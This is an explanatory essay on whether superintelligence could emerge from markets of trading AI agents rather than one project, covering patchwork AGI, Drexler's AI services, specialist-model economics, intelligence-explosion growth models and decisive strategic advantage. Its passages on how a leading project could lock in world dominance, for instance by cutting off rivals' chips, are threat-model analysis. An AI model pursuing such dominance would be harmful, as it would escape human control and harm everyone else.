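# Could superintelligence emerge from market competition rather than from a single AI project?

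## What would count as superintelligence without a single maker

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) system, or group of systems acting together, that outperforms large human organisations across most cognitive tasks. Writers on the subject have usually imagined a company or government that sets out to build a very capable system, succeeds, and then controls the result or fails to. In an alternative scenario with no single maker, many firms, developers and AI agents (AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal, usually with tools such as a web browser) compete and trade for their own ends. Their combined activity comes to outperform any human organisation, although nobody planned or owns that outcome.

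Whether superintelligence has a single maker matters for safety. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional AGI Safety* that most methods for making AI safe assume one powerful system with one developer. That developer can test the system, check how well its behaviour matches what people want, and add safeguards before release. If superintelligence instead emerges from many weaker systems interacting across companies, it is unclear who would do the testing or what they would test.

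### AGI, superintelligence and where to set the bar

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that one person can do. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set the threshold at the performance of the median human on most such tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many of these tasks, since current models already are despite lacking generality.

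Superintelligence is well above AGI, but definitions differ on how far above. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. He left open what such an intellect would run on and gave an ensemble of networked computers as one possibility, so the idea of a superintelligence with many parts dates back to at least 1998.

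The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom distinguished in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. It improves with more members or better organisation, and is strongest on work that can be divided into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. The collective form is the most obvious candidate for a market, but Bostrom also thought that each form could eventually bring about the others, so a superintelligence that began as many trading agents could later take another form.

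Genewein and colleagues instead require a superintelligence to exceed large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. This high bar avoids the question of whether an AI is an individual or a group, which is hard to answer because a single model already runs as a great many copies at once. Their example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about the size of a whole research field or a large corporation, working on one problem for ten years. A superintelligence would reliably beat such a group, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

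The experts in this comparison have only the technology of 2010. Some limit is necessary, though this date looks arbitrary, because people become more capable as their tools improve. A group with unlimited access to new tools could in principle match any superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer.

### Three claims that come apart

The idea that a superintelligence could emerge from competition contains three separate claims: many parties build it, its abilities lie in no single component, and nobody decided to make it. People who discuss the subject often fail to distinguish these claims, and then treat evidence for one as evidence for all three.

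The claim about components is the easiest to state exactly. *Superminds Test* (2026), a paper on societies of AI agents, uses a minimal definition of collective intelligence. Write fᵢ(x) for what agent i produces alone when it receives task x, and g for what the group produces when its members interact under some structure I. The group shows collective intelligence when

g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ(x),

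that is, when its result beats that of its best member working alone. The structure I does much of the work here. A thousand agents that never read each other's output are just a thousand separate agents, however able each one is. The inequality is also a low bar. A translator and an accountant clear it together if they can finish a job that neither could do alone, and nobody would call the pair superintelligent. It tests where an ability lies and leaves open how great the ability is.

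The meaning of "nobody decided to make it" is less clear, because somebody made every part of a market. The claim is that nobody chose the whole. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish modular systems that developers assemble on purpose, and can build safeguards into, from networks in which general ability appears spontaneously. They worry more about the spontaneous case, partly because people might not notice at first that it had happened.

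Four cases show how the claims differ. The first is a state project modelled on the Manhattan Project, and the second is today's race between AI laboratories. The third is a market of AI services, in which people and firms buy specialised AI tools and combine them. The fourth is an open network in which agents with different owners find one another, agree terms and pay each other. This network may or may not have an orchestrator, a program or agent that divides a task among other agents and combines their results.

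| Case | Many parties build it | Its abilities lie in no single component | Nobody decided to make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime-style state project | No: one authority directs all the contractors | Not necessarily: the product may be one model | No |
| Today's race between laboratories | In part: several rivals, each with its own system | Mostly no: one trained model holds most of the ability | No: many of the laboratories aim at AGI openly |
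| Market of AI services | Yes | Yes | In part: firms plan each service, nobody plans the whole |
| Open network of trading agents | Yes, though the agents may all run on one company's model | Yes | Yes, unless somebody adds an orchestrator for the purpose |

The idea of a single state project is still relevant. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks nuclear analogies are leading AI policy in the wrong direction. United States government funding looks rather different from such a project. Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, reports on the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department effort to speed up research with AI. Its money goes to 278 projects meant to use AI in science, rather than to a single programme to build superintelligence.

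Tomašev and colleagues note that the agents in a network may be copies of a single base model. A million people could then each own an agent that trades in the market, even though one company trained the model behind all of them. Whether "many parties" built the resulting superintelligence would depend on how much of its ability came from the model and how much from the trading.

In a fifth case, one company runs ten thousand copies of its own model in its own data centre, under an orchestrator that its engineers wrote. The system's abilities may well not lie in any single component, yet one maker built it on purpose. Genewein and colleagues likewise say that people may design multi-agent systems deliberately or that such systems may emerge from markets. So when an experiment finds that a team of agents outperforms its best member, it supports the claim that a system's abilities need not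 lie in a single component, but it provides very little evidence about whether a market or a company will put the team together.

### Are markets and states already superintelligent?

Some writers think superintelligence already exists. In *How to be the Superintelligence You've Been Waiting For* (2025), a talk at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, argued that religions, corporations, markets and democracies are the real superintelligences. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he reasoned that they all have capabilities that people lack on their own. One example he gave was Kaizen, the Japanese system of factory management after the Second World War. Managers can't teach every line worker everything about making a car, but when they gave workers well-chosen information about the wider process and their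 own place in it, the workers got better at improving their own step.

In a paper for CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, Danzig (2022) makes a more careful version of Weyl's argument. He treats markets, bureaucracies and machines as kinds of artificial intelligence. Each reduces the world to narrow inputs (prices, entries on a form, bits) and finds patterns in them at a speed and scale beyond any human mind. Groups also have well-understood advantages over individuals. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that random errors tend to cancel when people average their estimates, and that members can catch each other's wrong suggestions before the group wastes time on them.

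A good firm is clearly a collective intelligence by the inequality in *Superminds Test*, but Bostrom argued in 1998 that such groups are not superintelligences. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but in many fields they do much worse than a single brain. For example, you can't have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* also compares corporations with Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. Corporations come closest to the collective form, since they can handle work that splits into many human-sized pieces, such as designing a smartphone or running thousands of coffee shops at the same time. They don't have speed superintelligence, because no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute. They don't have quality superintelligence either, since ten thousand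 average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity. *Superintelligence 5* illustrates the limit on speed with the theft of chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can react only as fast as any other person would, and any thinking the company itself did about theft took place months or years before.

Some arithmetic suggests why adding people helps less than one might hope. Suppose a firm asks each of its staff for an idea and keeps the best one, and that the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The best of ten ideas will average about 123, the best of a hundred about 138 and the best of a thousand about 149, so each tenfold increase in staff adds less than the one before. These figures overstate the benefit, because colleagues tend to share blind spots and somebody still has to recognise the best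 idea on sight. When the Go program AlphaGo played its 37th move against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a human expert at first thought it was a mistake, and a committee of strong players would probably have voted it down.

A thought experiment from online debates about AI involves a market of fifteen housecats. Each lives behind its own wall, and they trade by dropping things down a chute in return for treats. A cat has around 10 trillion synapses and a human around 150 trillion, so the fifteen cats together have about as many as one person. They would gain something from trade, since one cat might specialise in hunting and another in exploring. But no pattern of trade would let them learn abstract mathematics, as a person can. The chute carries too little information for fifteen small brains to work as one large one, and no cat could do any part of the mathematics itself.

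The cat example is a good argument against the idea that trade by itself turns weak minds into a strong one, but a weaker argument against the claim about AI agents. It relies on very limited traders and a very narrow communication channel, and AI agents may differ on both counts. Current models can already do abstract mathematics, and Tomašev and colleagues stress that digital agents can communicate at very high bandwidth. We would need experiments to find out how much a market of such agents gains over its best member.

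Some people instead conclude from the likeness between markets and machines that worry about future AI is misplaced because the real danger is already here. Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, attributed an argument of this kind to the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. He replied that fusion power plants would resemble stars in many ways, but that doesn't mean nobody will ever build one. Some of his readers objected that Chiang was writing about capitalism and using AI only as a lens. Even if they are right, the resemblance between markets and AI does not show that superintelligent AI will never be built.

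If superintelligence only means outperforming one person, almost any competent organisation qualifies, and markets produced superintelligence centuries ago. The question stops being trivial if a superintelligence must outperform large human organisations, because Weyl's firms and bureaucracies are then part of the standard rather than candidates for superintelligence.

That still leaves a gap, because the world economy is vastly larger than a group of tens of thousands of experts and has better tools than anyone had in 2010, so it would beat such a group at a great many things. Who does the thinking therefore also has to matter. Tomašev and colleagues concede that letting humans take part arguably makes the idea trivial, so they look at the scope of the human role. If the agents set the objectives, do the coordinating, and give people only narrow or physical jobs, the system still counts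 in a weaker sense. Today's corporations and democracies don't qualify, since people set their objectives and do most of their coordinating.

Weyl would probably object to drawing this line, because he thinks that separating digital systems from people makes the systems dangerous and less useful. He may be right, but that is a view about how engineers should build AI. It leaves open whether AI systems with many different owners could come to outperform a large, well-run human organisation across most cognitive work, with people in minor roles at most.

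### Three views of how it might happen

Three answers dominate the debate. The first, which goes back to the engineer Eric Drexler, is that a market of AI services reaches superintelligence before any single system does, perhaps through a "patchwork AGI", meaning general ability that first appears in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. The second is that one project pulls ahead of the others, most likely through recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research and the better AI that results speeds it up further. The third is that a few rivals build superintelligence deliberately, and none can stop while the others continue.

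## The view that a market of AI services gets there first

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that AI improves through research and development, which consists of many separate jobs. Companies have commercial reasons to automate those jobs one at a time, and no single system has to do all of them. Drexler called the end point Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a range of AI services wide enough to cover any task, including building new services. Most early writing about superintelligence instead pictured one machine that improves its own design and keeps getting better at doing so.

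### Improvement without a self-improving machine

Drexler bases his case on the assumption that progress in AI lets people automate human tasks bit by bit, with no task permanently out of reach. The parts of AI research that people still do themselves are human tasks, so he concludes that progress in AI will let people automate those too, and that each part they automate will speed up the next round of progress.

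That is recursive self-improvement across a whole industry. One program might search for better network designs while another helps to lay out chips, and neither needs the other's information. Drexler cited early examples from 2017, in which researchers used reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) to discover better training algorithms and network designs. People still had to tell these programs where to search. He expected new ideas to depend on human insight for some time, but thought that automating just the routine work of testing them could speed up research a lot.

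The products of this research don't have to look like agents either. A translation system might draw on superhuman knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but its job would still be to take in one text and put out another. Its developers would train and test the next version elsewhere, so the copy in use would never modify itself.

It is less obvious how a collection of such services could be general. Drexler defined general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new abilities, and treated that ability as one more service. He pictured services as tiles that cover the space of all tasks. A request that lands on a tile goes straight to that service, while one that falls into a gap goes to a service that builds services. This is slow and takes many resources the first time, but later requests of the same kind take far fewer.

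To find the right tile, a program can represent every task and every service as a list of numbers, arranged so that similar items get similar lists. For a task q and a service k it then computes

similarity(q, k) = (q · k) / (|q| |k|),

which is close to 1 when the two are very alike and close to 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. The task goes to the service with the highest score. Online shops already match customers to products in much the same way. Drexler cited an algorithm that could pick the 100 nearest matches from more than ten million items in milliseconds, and Alibaba was using it on billions of products and customers. So a market could contain millions of specialists and still find candidates for a job almost instantly. Checking that the chosen specialist does the job well is a separate problem, and probably a much harder one.

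Drexler thought a self-contained AGI agent would have little to offer buyers in a market of AI services. Its makers would have to combine all the services' abilities in one system, which would make the engineering harder and give them nothing new to sell. Because so many people want to build such an agent, he still expected someone to do it eventually unless others actively prevented it, but by then the world would already have superintelligent services.

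CAIS is a theory about how the system is structured, and Drexler left open who would own it. He wrote that automated research is compatible with both strong and weak centralisation, and that fast progress built on one company's private tools could open wide gaps between competitors and leave the strongest abilities with a leader. A single company that ran every service would fit the model. CAIS therefore supports the claim that a superintelligence's abilities could be spread across many components, but it offers little evidence about whether many parties would build it.

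### Will services stay tools?

Drexler expected people to keep making strategic decisions. Competition might push them to hand over split-second choices in markets and on battlefields, but strategy is slow enough for a person to read and judge an AI's advice.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen had already argued against this kind of arrangement in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A tool AI gives an answer and leaves the action to a person. That person costs money and takes time, so a competitor who lets the system act by itself will tend to win. In high-speed trading, for example, trades happen too fast for a human to approve each order.

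More interestingly, Gwern argued that agency also makes a system better at thinking. A system that chooses which data to learn from, which calculations to spend more effort on and which experiment to run next will get more out of the same resources than one that processes whatever it receives. Part of the evidence was reinforcement learning used to design neural networks, a line of work that Drexler later listed as automation without agents. Both readings seem fair to me, because those programs did act step by step towards a goal, but only within a narrow task that engineers had set.

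Companies now sell AI agents widely, as Gwern predicted. This is evidence against Drexler's picture of bounded tools under human direction, but not against superintelligence emerging from a market, because agents can trade too.

### How a patchwork could become general

The patchwork AGI hypothesis of Tomašev and colleagues starts from the uneven skills of AI agents. The same model can reason at PhD level on a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. No single agent is good at everything, but different agents have different weaknesses.

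A frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses often settle for something cheaper that is good enough. This demand supports many specialised agents. Some differ in their training. Others run on the same model but differ in their scaffolding, the instructions and code that developers add to a model to make it good at one kind of work, often at the expense of other kinds. Tomašev and colleagues expect specialists to survive even if frontier models become much cheaper, since a specialist might still cost slightly less.

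Specialists can't combine their skills unless they can communicate, so the argument also needs shared standards. Two already exist. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives models a common way to connect to outside tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different makers find each other and pass tasks along. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves. The network will stay sparse if using other people's agents remains expensive and awkward, but it could become dense very quickly if those transaction costs fall to nearly zero.

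Their worked example is a financial analysis report. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, works out the trends from those figures and the market news. Agent A then combines everything into a summary. None of the agents could produce the analysis alone.

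Tomašev and colleagues think general ability could appear suddenly, because a network could hold all the skills it needs for some time before anyone combines them well. Suppose a job needs ten handoffs and fails if any one goes to the wrong agent. An orchestrator that picks the right agent 80% of the time will finish about 11% of such jobs, while one that does so 98% of the time will finish about 82%. The network would go from nearly useless to fairly reliable at this work without any improvement in the agents that do it. Somebody might introduce the better orchestrator by hand, or an automated process might produce it. Agents might also manage without one by buying or borrowing skills directly from each other.

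Tomašev and colleagues are not entirely consistent about what people would do in this economy. In the mature version they describe, people mainly orchestrate and verify work. But their test for whether a network with human members counts as a patchwork AGI requires the agents to do the coordinating, so this economy would have to change further to qualify.

### Earlier leaps in intelligence

The economic argument gives reasons for a market to form. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) gives a historical reason to expect intelligence to come from groups. It argues that the idea of a single titanic mind is almost certainly wrong, because earlier explosions of intelligence created new social units rather than better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language let knowledge build up over generations.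 Writing, law and bureaucracy then moved some of the thinking into institutions. Sumerian grain accounting, for example, worked even though a scribe who kept the accounts didn't understand what they did for the wider economy.

Evans and Agüera y Arcas see the same pattern inside current models. In experiments on the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, they and other colleagues found that the models' written reasoning resembled a debate, with different perspectives used to question and check one another. Accuracy on hard problems depended partly on this pattern, since strengthening it changed the results. Nobody had trained the models to reason this way, and the behaviour increased when developers rewarded models only for correct answers.

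This is a good argument that useful reasoning often has a social structure, but it gives little reason to expect a market to produce superintelligence. The debate in DeepSeek-R1 takes place inside one model that one company trained. If a single model can hold such a debate internally, its developer can get some of the benefits of a group without outside partners.

The history is also less one-sided than Evans and colleagues suggest. They cite the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's work on primates, which links larger groups to a larger neocortex, so individual brains improved too. Humans later had to rely on language and institutions partly because they couldn't enlarge a brain or copy its contents into another one, as AI developers can with models.

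Other researchers at Google have made related arguments. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, think the bottleneck in AI is moving from absorbing data to generating new data, and that natural intelligence has emerged in networks of interacting agents. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that AGI may arrive through societies of agents whose combined abilities exceed those of any one model. These papers, like most of the recent work on this view, have overlapping authors who work for the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups.

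### From weaker parts to AGI parts

Genewein and colleagues include collectives of agents among four paths from AGI to superintelligence. The others are more computing power and data, new kinds of AI methods, and recursive self-improvement. The paths can run in parallel, and progress on one may help the others. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists the same four.

The collective path could take two forms. AGI agents might trade in an economy where each responds to local incentives, or they might work under central direction, perhaps as copies of one agent. Human organisations need layers of managers because a chief executive can't talk to everyone. An AGI chief executive could talk to virtually every employee, which would make a very large centralised organisation more practical than it is for people.

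In the patchwork hypothesis, Tomašev and colleagues ask how a group of agents that each fall short of AGI could reach it, whereas Genewein and colleagues ask how a group of agents that are each already AGI could go further. Agents in the patchwork need each other because each lacks some skills. Members of a group of AGIs can all do roughly the same things, so the group would gain mainly from working on many things at once, unless specialising made its members better or cheaper.

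Genewein and colleagues describe how specialisation could lead to more specialisation. It saves resources, the group uses the savings to grow, and a larger group has room for new specialities. Einstein, for example, could not have worked out general relativity if he had also needed to grow his own food. But they say that specialisation in today's AI groups is often superficial, because developers give copies of one general model different instructions. The gains often come from running copies in parallel, and Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear whether this will change.

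### Do specialists keep their place?

The market view requires many agents whose abilities come from different sources. If one general model is the best choice for nearly every job, a network of agents built on it may have many owners, but most of its ability will come from the company that trained the model.

Drexler had reasonable grounds in 2019 for expecting specialised AI systems to last. Systems then were narrow, and he thought it would be surprising if one network design turned out to be best for playing Go, recognising faces and translating French. He also expected machines to specialise for the same reason people do. Chemists and accountants, for example, train separately because their knowledge overlaps little.

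Drexler's own account reveals a weakness in the comparison. People specialise partly because learning is slow and nobody can copy a skill directly from one person to another. He noted that AI systems can transfer knowledge by download. Once a developer has trained a model in chemistry and accounting, every copy has both skills.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, was sceptical of many of Drexler's conclusions in *Comments on CAIS* (2019). His *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020) explains why narrow training may not be enough. Developers can train a system directly for a task when they have plenty of examples. They can't do that for running a company, where the results of a decision may take years to appear and there are few comparable cases. Human chief executives can do the job because they use general skills they learned elsewhere. Ngo expected AI systems to learn such jobs the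 same way, by generalising from other tasks.

Drexler could reply that services don't have to be narrow. He wrote that "comprehensive" in CAIS means in effect what "general" means in AGI, and that coordinating other services is itself a service. This reply makes the theory harder to refute but less informative. If a service can be as broad as its developer likes, one company's general model counts as a service, and CAIS no longer predicts a market of specialists.

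BloombergGPT is a useful test of specialist models because finance seems to suit them. Bloomberg trained this 50-billion-parameter language model on general text and its own large archive of financial documents, and announced it in March 2023. Li, Chan and colleagues compared it with general models later that year in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* On a series of questions about company reports, many requiring arithmetic, GPT-4, which OpenAI had not built for finance, scored about 76% and BloombergGPT about 43%.

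In the same study, smaller models tuned for one job still beat GPT-4 at some tasks, such as picking out names in financial agreements. General language models also haven't replaced AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, though they can use it as a tool. But BloombergGPT's results suggest that models specialized in a broad professional field are vulnerable, and a patchwork AGI would need those specialists most.

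Cost is a better defence of specialists than skill, but it depends on more than the price of a model. Suppose a general model costs c_G per task and succeeds with probability p_G, while a specialist costs c_S and succeeds with probability p_S. A failure costs the buyer L, and finding and checking the specialist costs t. The specialist is the better buy when

c_G − c_S > (p_G − p_S)L + t.

Suppose the general model costs $1 and succeeds 98% of the time, the specialist costs 10 cents and succeeds 95% of the time, and the transaction cost t is zero. The specialist saves 90 cents but fails three more times in every hundred, so it is the better choice only if a failure costs less than $30. If both prices fall tenfold, the saving shrinks to 9 cents and the limit falls to $3. A transaction cost of 10 cents would then exceed the saving, making the specialist the worse choice even if failures cost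 nothing.

Prices have fallen about this fast. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has dropped by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, or 13 on another measure. So specialists may stay slightly cheaper, as Tomašev and colleagues say, but the saving often won't be worth the trouble. The main exceptions are very high-volume work where mistakes do little harm, and work that needs the newest models, which may keep needing much more computing power than older ones.

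There is decent evidence that sending easy work to cheaper models saves money. In *FrugalGPT* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested a system that tries a cheap model first, scores its answer, and moves to a more expensive model only if the score is too low. It matched GPT-4, the best single model in their tests, at up to 98% lower cost. But most of the cheaper models were general models too. Routing also doesn't require a market. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, both from OpenAI. And buyers don't always choose the cheaper model. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, reported in mid-2025 that businesses tended to move to the best new model even when older ones had become far cheaper.

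Some agents will keep their place in the market because of what they can access. A bank's agent can move money from an account, and a hospital's agent can read patient records, however clever other agents become. This access gives agents a lasting reason to deal with each other, but it is much weaker evidence that the network's intelligence would come from their dealings.

### When one model can do the whole job

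The patchwork argument also relied on the limits of single models in 2025. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models had a time horizon of less than three hours on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds about half the time. If no model can manage a day's work, dividing the work among several agents looks like a natural solution.

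Single developers' systems have since gone far beyond this. Genewein and colleagues' examples from 2026 include a port of Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. OpenAI's systems found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them. They also wrote hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many with computer-checkable proofs. Some of this work may have used many copies of a model at once, but most of it came from one company's models rather than from specialist systems that had different owners and traded skills.

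Some people in the industry think a single model has already reached AGI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who said "AGI has arrived" after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who said he personally thinks "we're there". Neither defined AGI or gave a test for it.

The model's results on ARC-AGI-3 are more informative. This benchmark puts an agent in unfamiliar environments without instructions, so the agent has to work out the goal and how to reach it. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. The system around a model clearly matters a great deal, as Tomašev and colleagues would expect. But here the improvement came from letting one model keep its earlier reasoning, without adding a second agent with complementary skills.

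In the financial report example, agents B, C and D differ mainly in their tools: one can search, one can read documents and one can run code. A developer can now give all three tools to a single capable model. Dividing the work might still be cheaper or faster, but the group no longer has any ability that a single model couldn't also have.

This makes it unlikely that AGI will appear first in a network of agents that all fall well short of it. The market has a similar timing problem at higher levels of ability. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task will fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford it, but an organisation with $1 billion could have done it ten years earlier.

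These objections are weaker against the collective path to superintelligence than against the patchwork path to AGI. Genewein and colleagues consider the possibility that individual models level off near human ability, perhaps because they learn mostly from human concepts and struggle to form new ones. Further progress could then come mainly from larger and better-organised groups of models. If individual models keep improving, a group may still do more than a single model can, but the company with the best model could run the whole group itself.

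## The view that one project pulls ahead

A company with the best model can also use it to build the next one. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

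### Does better AI keep making better AI?

Good's argument has a gap. A smarter machine is better at designing machines, but the next improvement may also be harder to find. If difficulty rises faster than ability, each round of improvement will be smaller than the one before, and the explosion will gradually stop.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to write at length about the dangers of superintelligence, asked in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) what returns an AI would get from using its thinking to improve its own thinking. He had earlier compared the process to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out if each fission sets off slightly less than one more on average and grows if it sets off slightly more than one. In the first pile, built in Chicago in 1942, the average reached 1.0006 and the power doubled about every two minutes.

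Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns was human evolution. Human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and evolution produced the difference in a few million years, yet humans can do things like science that chimpanzees can't do at all. This suggests that improvements to brains didn't become steeply harder to find or less useful along the way. But natural selection didn't get better at finding improvements as brains grew, so human evolution is weak evidence about a process in which the system being improved also searches for the improvements.

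Bostrom's 2014 book put the same question as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once an AI supplies most of the effort itself, optimisation power grows with the AI's own ability.

Bostrom used "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources big enough to let one actor dominate the world. He argued that whether a project gets one depends on how long the intelligence explosion takes compared with the gap between projects. If it takes weeks, a lead of a few months is enough for one project to finish before any other starts. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

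### Why the growth law matters

A toy model makes this more precise. The leading project starts with an ability of 1.0 and its rival with 0.9, in arbitrary units, and both follow the same law of growth. The table shows the results under three laws, where x is a project's ability and t is time.

| Growth law | Time for the leader to reach 100 | Rival's ability at that time |
|---|---|---|
| dx/dt = √x (slower than exponential) | 18 | 99 |
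| dx/dt = x (exponential) | 4.6 | 90 |
| dx/dt = x² (hyperbolic) | 0.99 | 8.3 |

The rival always has 90% of the leader's ability under exponential growth, and slowly catches up in percentage terms under the square-root law. Only the last law lets a small lead turn into a huge one.

The square law isn't as exotic as it looks. In a 1996 essay, Yudkowsky supposed that computer speeds double after every two years of research, and asked what would happen if the researchers were AIs running on those computers. After the first doubling they would think twice as fast, so the next would take one year, then six months, then three. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. The equation dx/dt = x² has exactly this property, since the time needed to double halves with every doubling. Its solution is

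x(t) = x₀ / (1 − x₀t),

where x₀ is the starting level. The leader's ability goes to infinity at time 1 and the rival's at time 1.11.

No real system grows to infinity. Genewein and colleagues note that in finite systems, frictions usually slow growth long before that point and bend the curve into an S. If both projects hit the same ceiling, the rival will reach it slightly after the leader.

If one unit of time is three years, then under the square law the rival reaches every level four months after the leader. Under exponential growth the delay is 3.8 months. The rival doesn't fall further behind in time, but the leader can do more in four months as growth speeds up. An explosion therefore gives one project a lasting advantage only if that project uses the interval to do something its rival can't undo, such as cutting off the rival's supply of chips.

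The model so far assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader. Suppose instead that spillovers close part of the gap. If x is the leader's ability and y the rival's, the rival now follows

dy/dt = y² + s(x − y),

where s measures how fast it can copy. With s = 1, copying alone would halve the gap in about two years, and the rival will be at 23 instead of 8 when the leader reaches 100. With s = 5, copying alone would halve the gap in five months. The rival will then be at 94, which hardly counts as being behind.

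But with this kind of growth, a rival that copies at a fixed speed eventually falls behind. It gains on the leader in percentage terms only while its own ability is below s. With s = 5, it gets to within 1% of the leader early on and then starts to fall further behind. If growth continued until the leader reached 10,000, the rival would be at only about 1,400. For spillovers to keep the gap small during an explosion, copying has to speed up too. That could happen, since a rival's AI can also help it reverse-engineer the leader's work, but it isn't guaranteed just because copying has been fast enough so far.

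### How a lead might become permanent

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, gives a timeline for how this could happen. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its domestic rivals and focuses on AI that can do AI research. At first, its AI assistants speed up algorithmic progress by 50%. During 2027 they become better than any human programmer and then any human researcher. By then progress is around fifty times faster than its old rate, so six months bring about 25 years of ordinary progress.

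Spillovers matter even in this scenario. China steals the parameters of one of OpenBrain's models early in 2027, which keeps China's leading project close enough to be a threat, and much of the plot is about the pressure this puts on OpenBrain. So although *AI 2027* describes about as strong a version of the explosion as anyone has written out in detail, it doesn't assume that a single project would get far ahead of all the others.

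A lead can also become permanent without an intelligence explosion. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for RAND, an American policy research organisation, models competition between two economic blocs. It tracks the leader's advantage in AI quality, how widely its economy uses AI, and hardware. In the model, better AI gets more use, the experience from that use improves the AI, and the profits pay for more hardware. Sytsma calls the outcome a decisive economic advantage if these feedbacks widen the gap until the follower can do nothing to restore the balance on a timescale that matters.

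A cut-down version of his model, without hardware or capital, shows the mechanism. Let Q be the lead in quality and D the lead in deployment, and suppose each would fade at 20% a year if left alone, because rivals copy and catch up:

dQ/dt = −0.2Q + kD

dD/dt = −0.2D + kQ

Here k is how strongly each lead strengthens the other. If the two leads start out equal and k is 0.1, both shrink by about 10% a year. If k is 0.3, both grow by about 10% a year, even though neither would have lasted on its own. Sytsma therefore concludes that an intelligence explosion would be sufficient for lasting dominance but isn't necessary.

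His simulations cover thousands of combinations of assumptions. Early leads fade in some cases and modest leads compound into extreme ones in others. He finds that followers do much better if they act early, and that they can sometimes break the slower, economic kind of feedback but have little chance against an explosion that is already under way.

Sytsma acknowledges that his model is limited by its assumptions that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that nobody loses control of it. Another limit is that the model's actors are blocs rather than individual projects. A bloc could pull ahead because it contains one dominant laboratory or a thriving market of AI firms that trade with each other. Sytsma's results are therefore good evidence that leads can compound, but they don't show that the leader would be one project.

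### Hanson's case for a shared takeoff

The best-known argument against a single winner comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. Yudkowsky thought a project that began small could outgrow the rest of the world, while Hanson expected the world to grow together. Hanson accepted that growth could become extremely fast. In an article published the same year, he noted that growth had already jumped twice, with farming and then with industry, and suggested that after another such jump the world economy might double every week to every month.

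Hanson argued that most progress comes from many small improvements made in many different places, and that grand insights are rare and account for little of it. He expected AI to work the same way. A capable mind would need a huge stock of useful content (facts, skills and tools), and clever overall design would matter less. He thought no single project could produce all that content faster than everyone else combined. Firms that bought and borrowed from each other would beat one that tried to make everything itself, just as a city that refuses to trade falls behind its neighbours.

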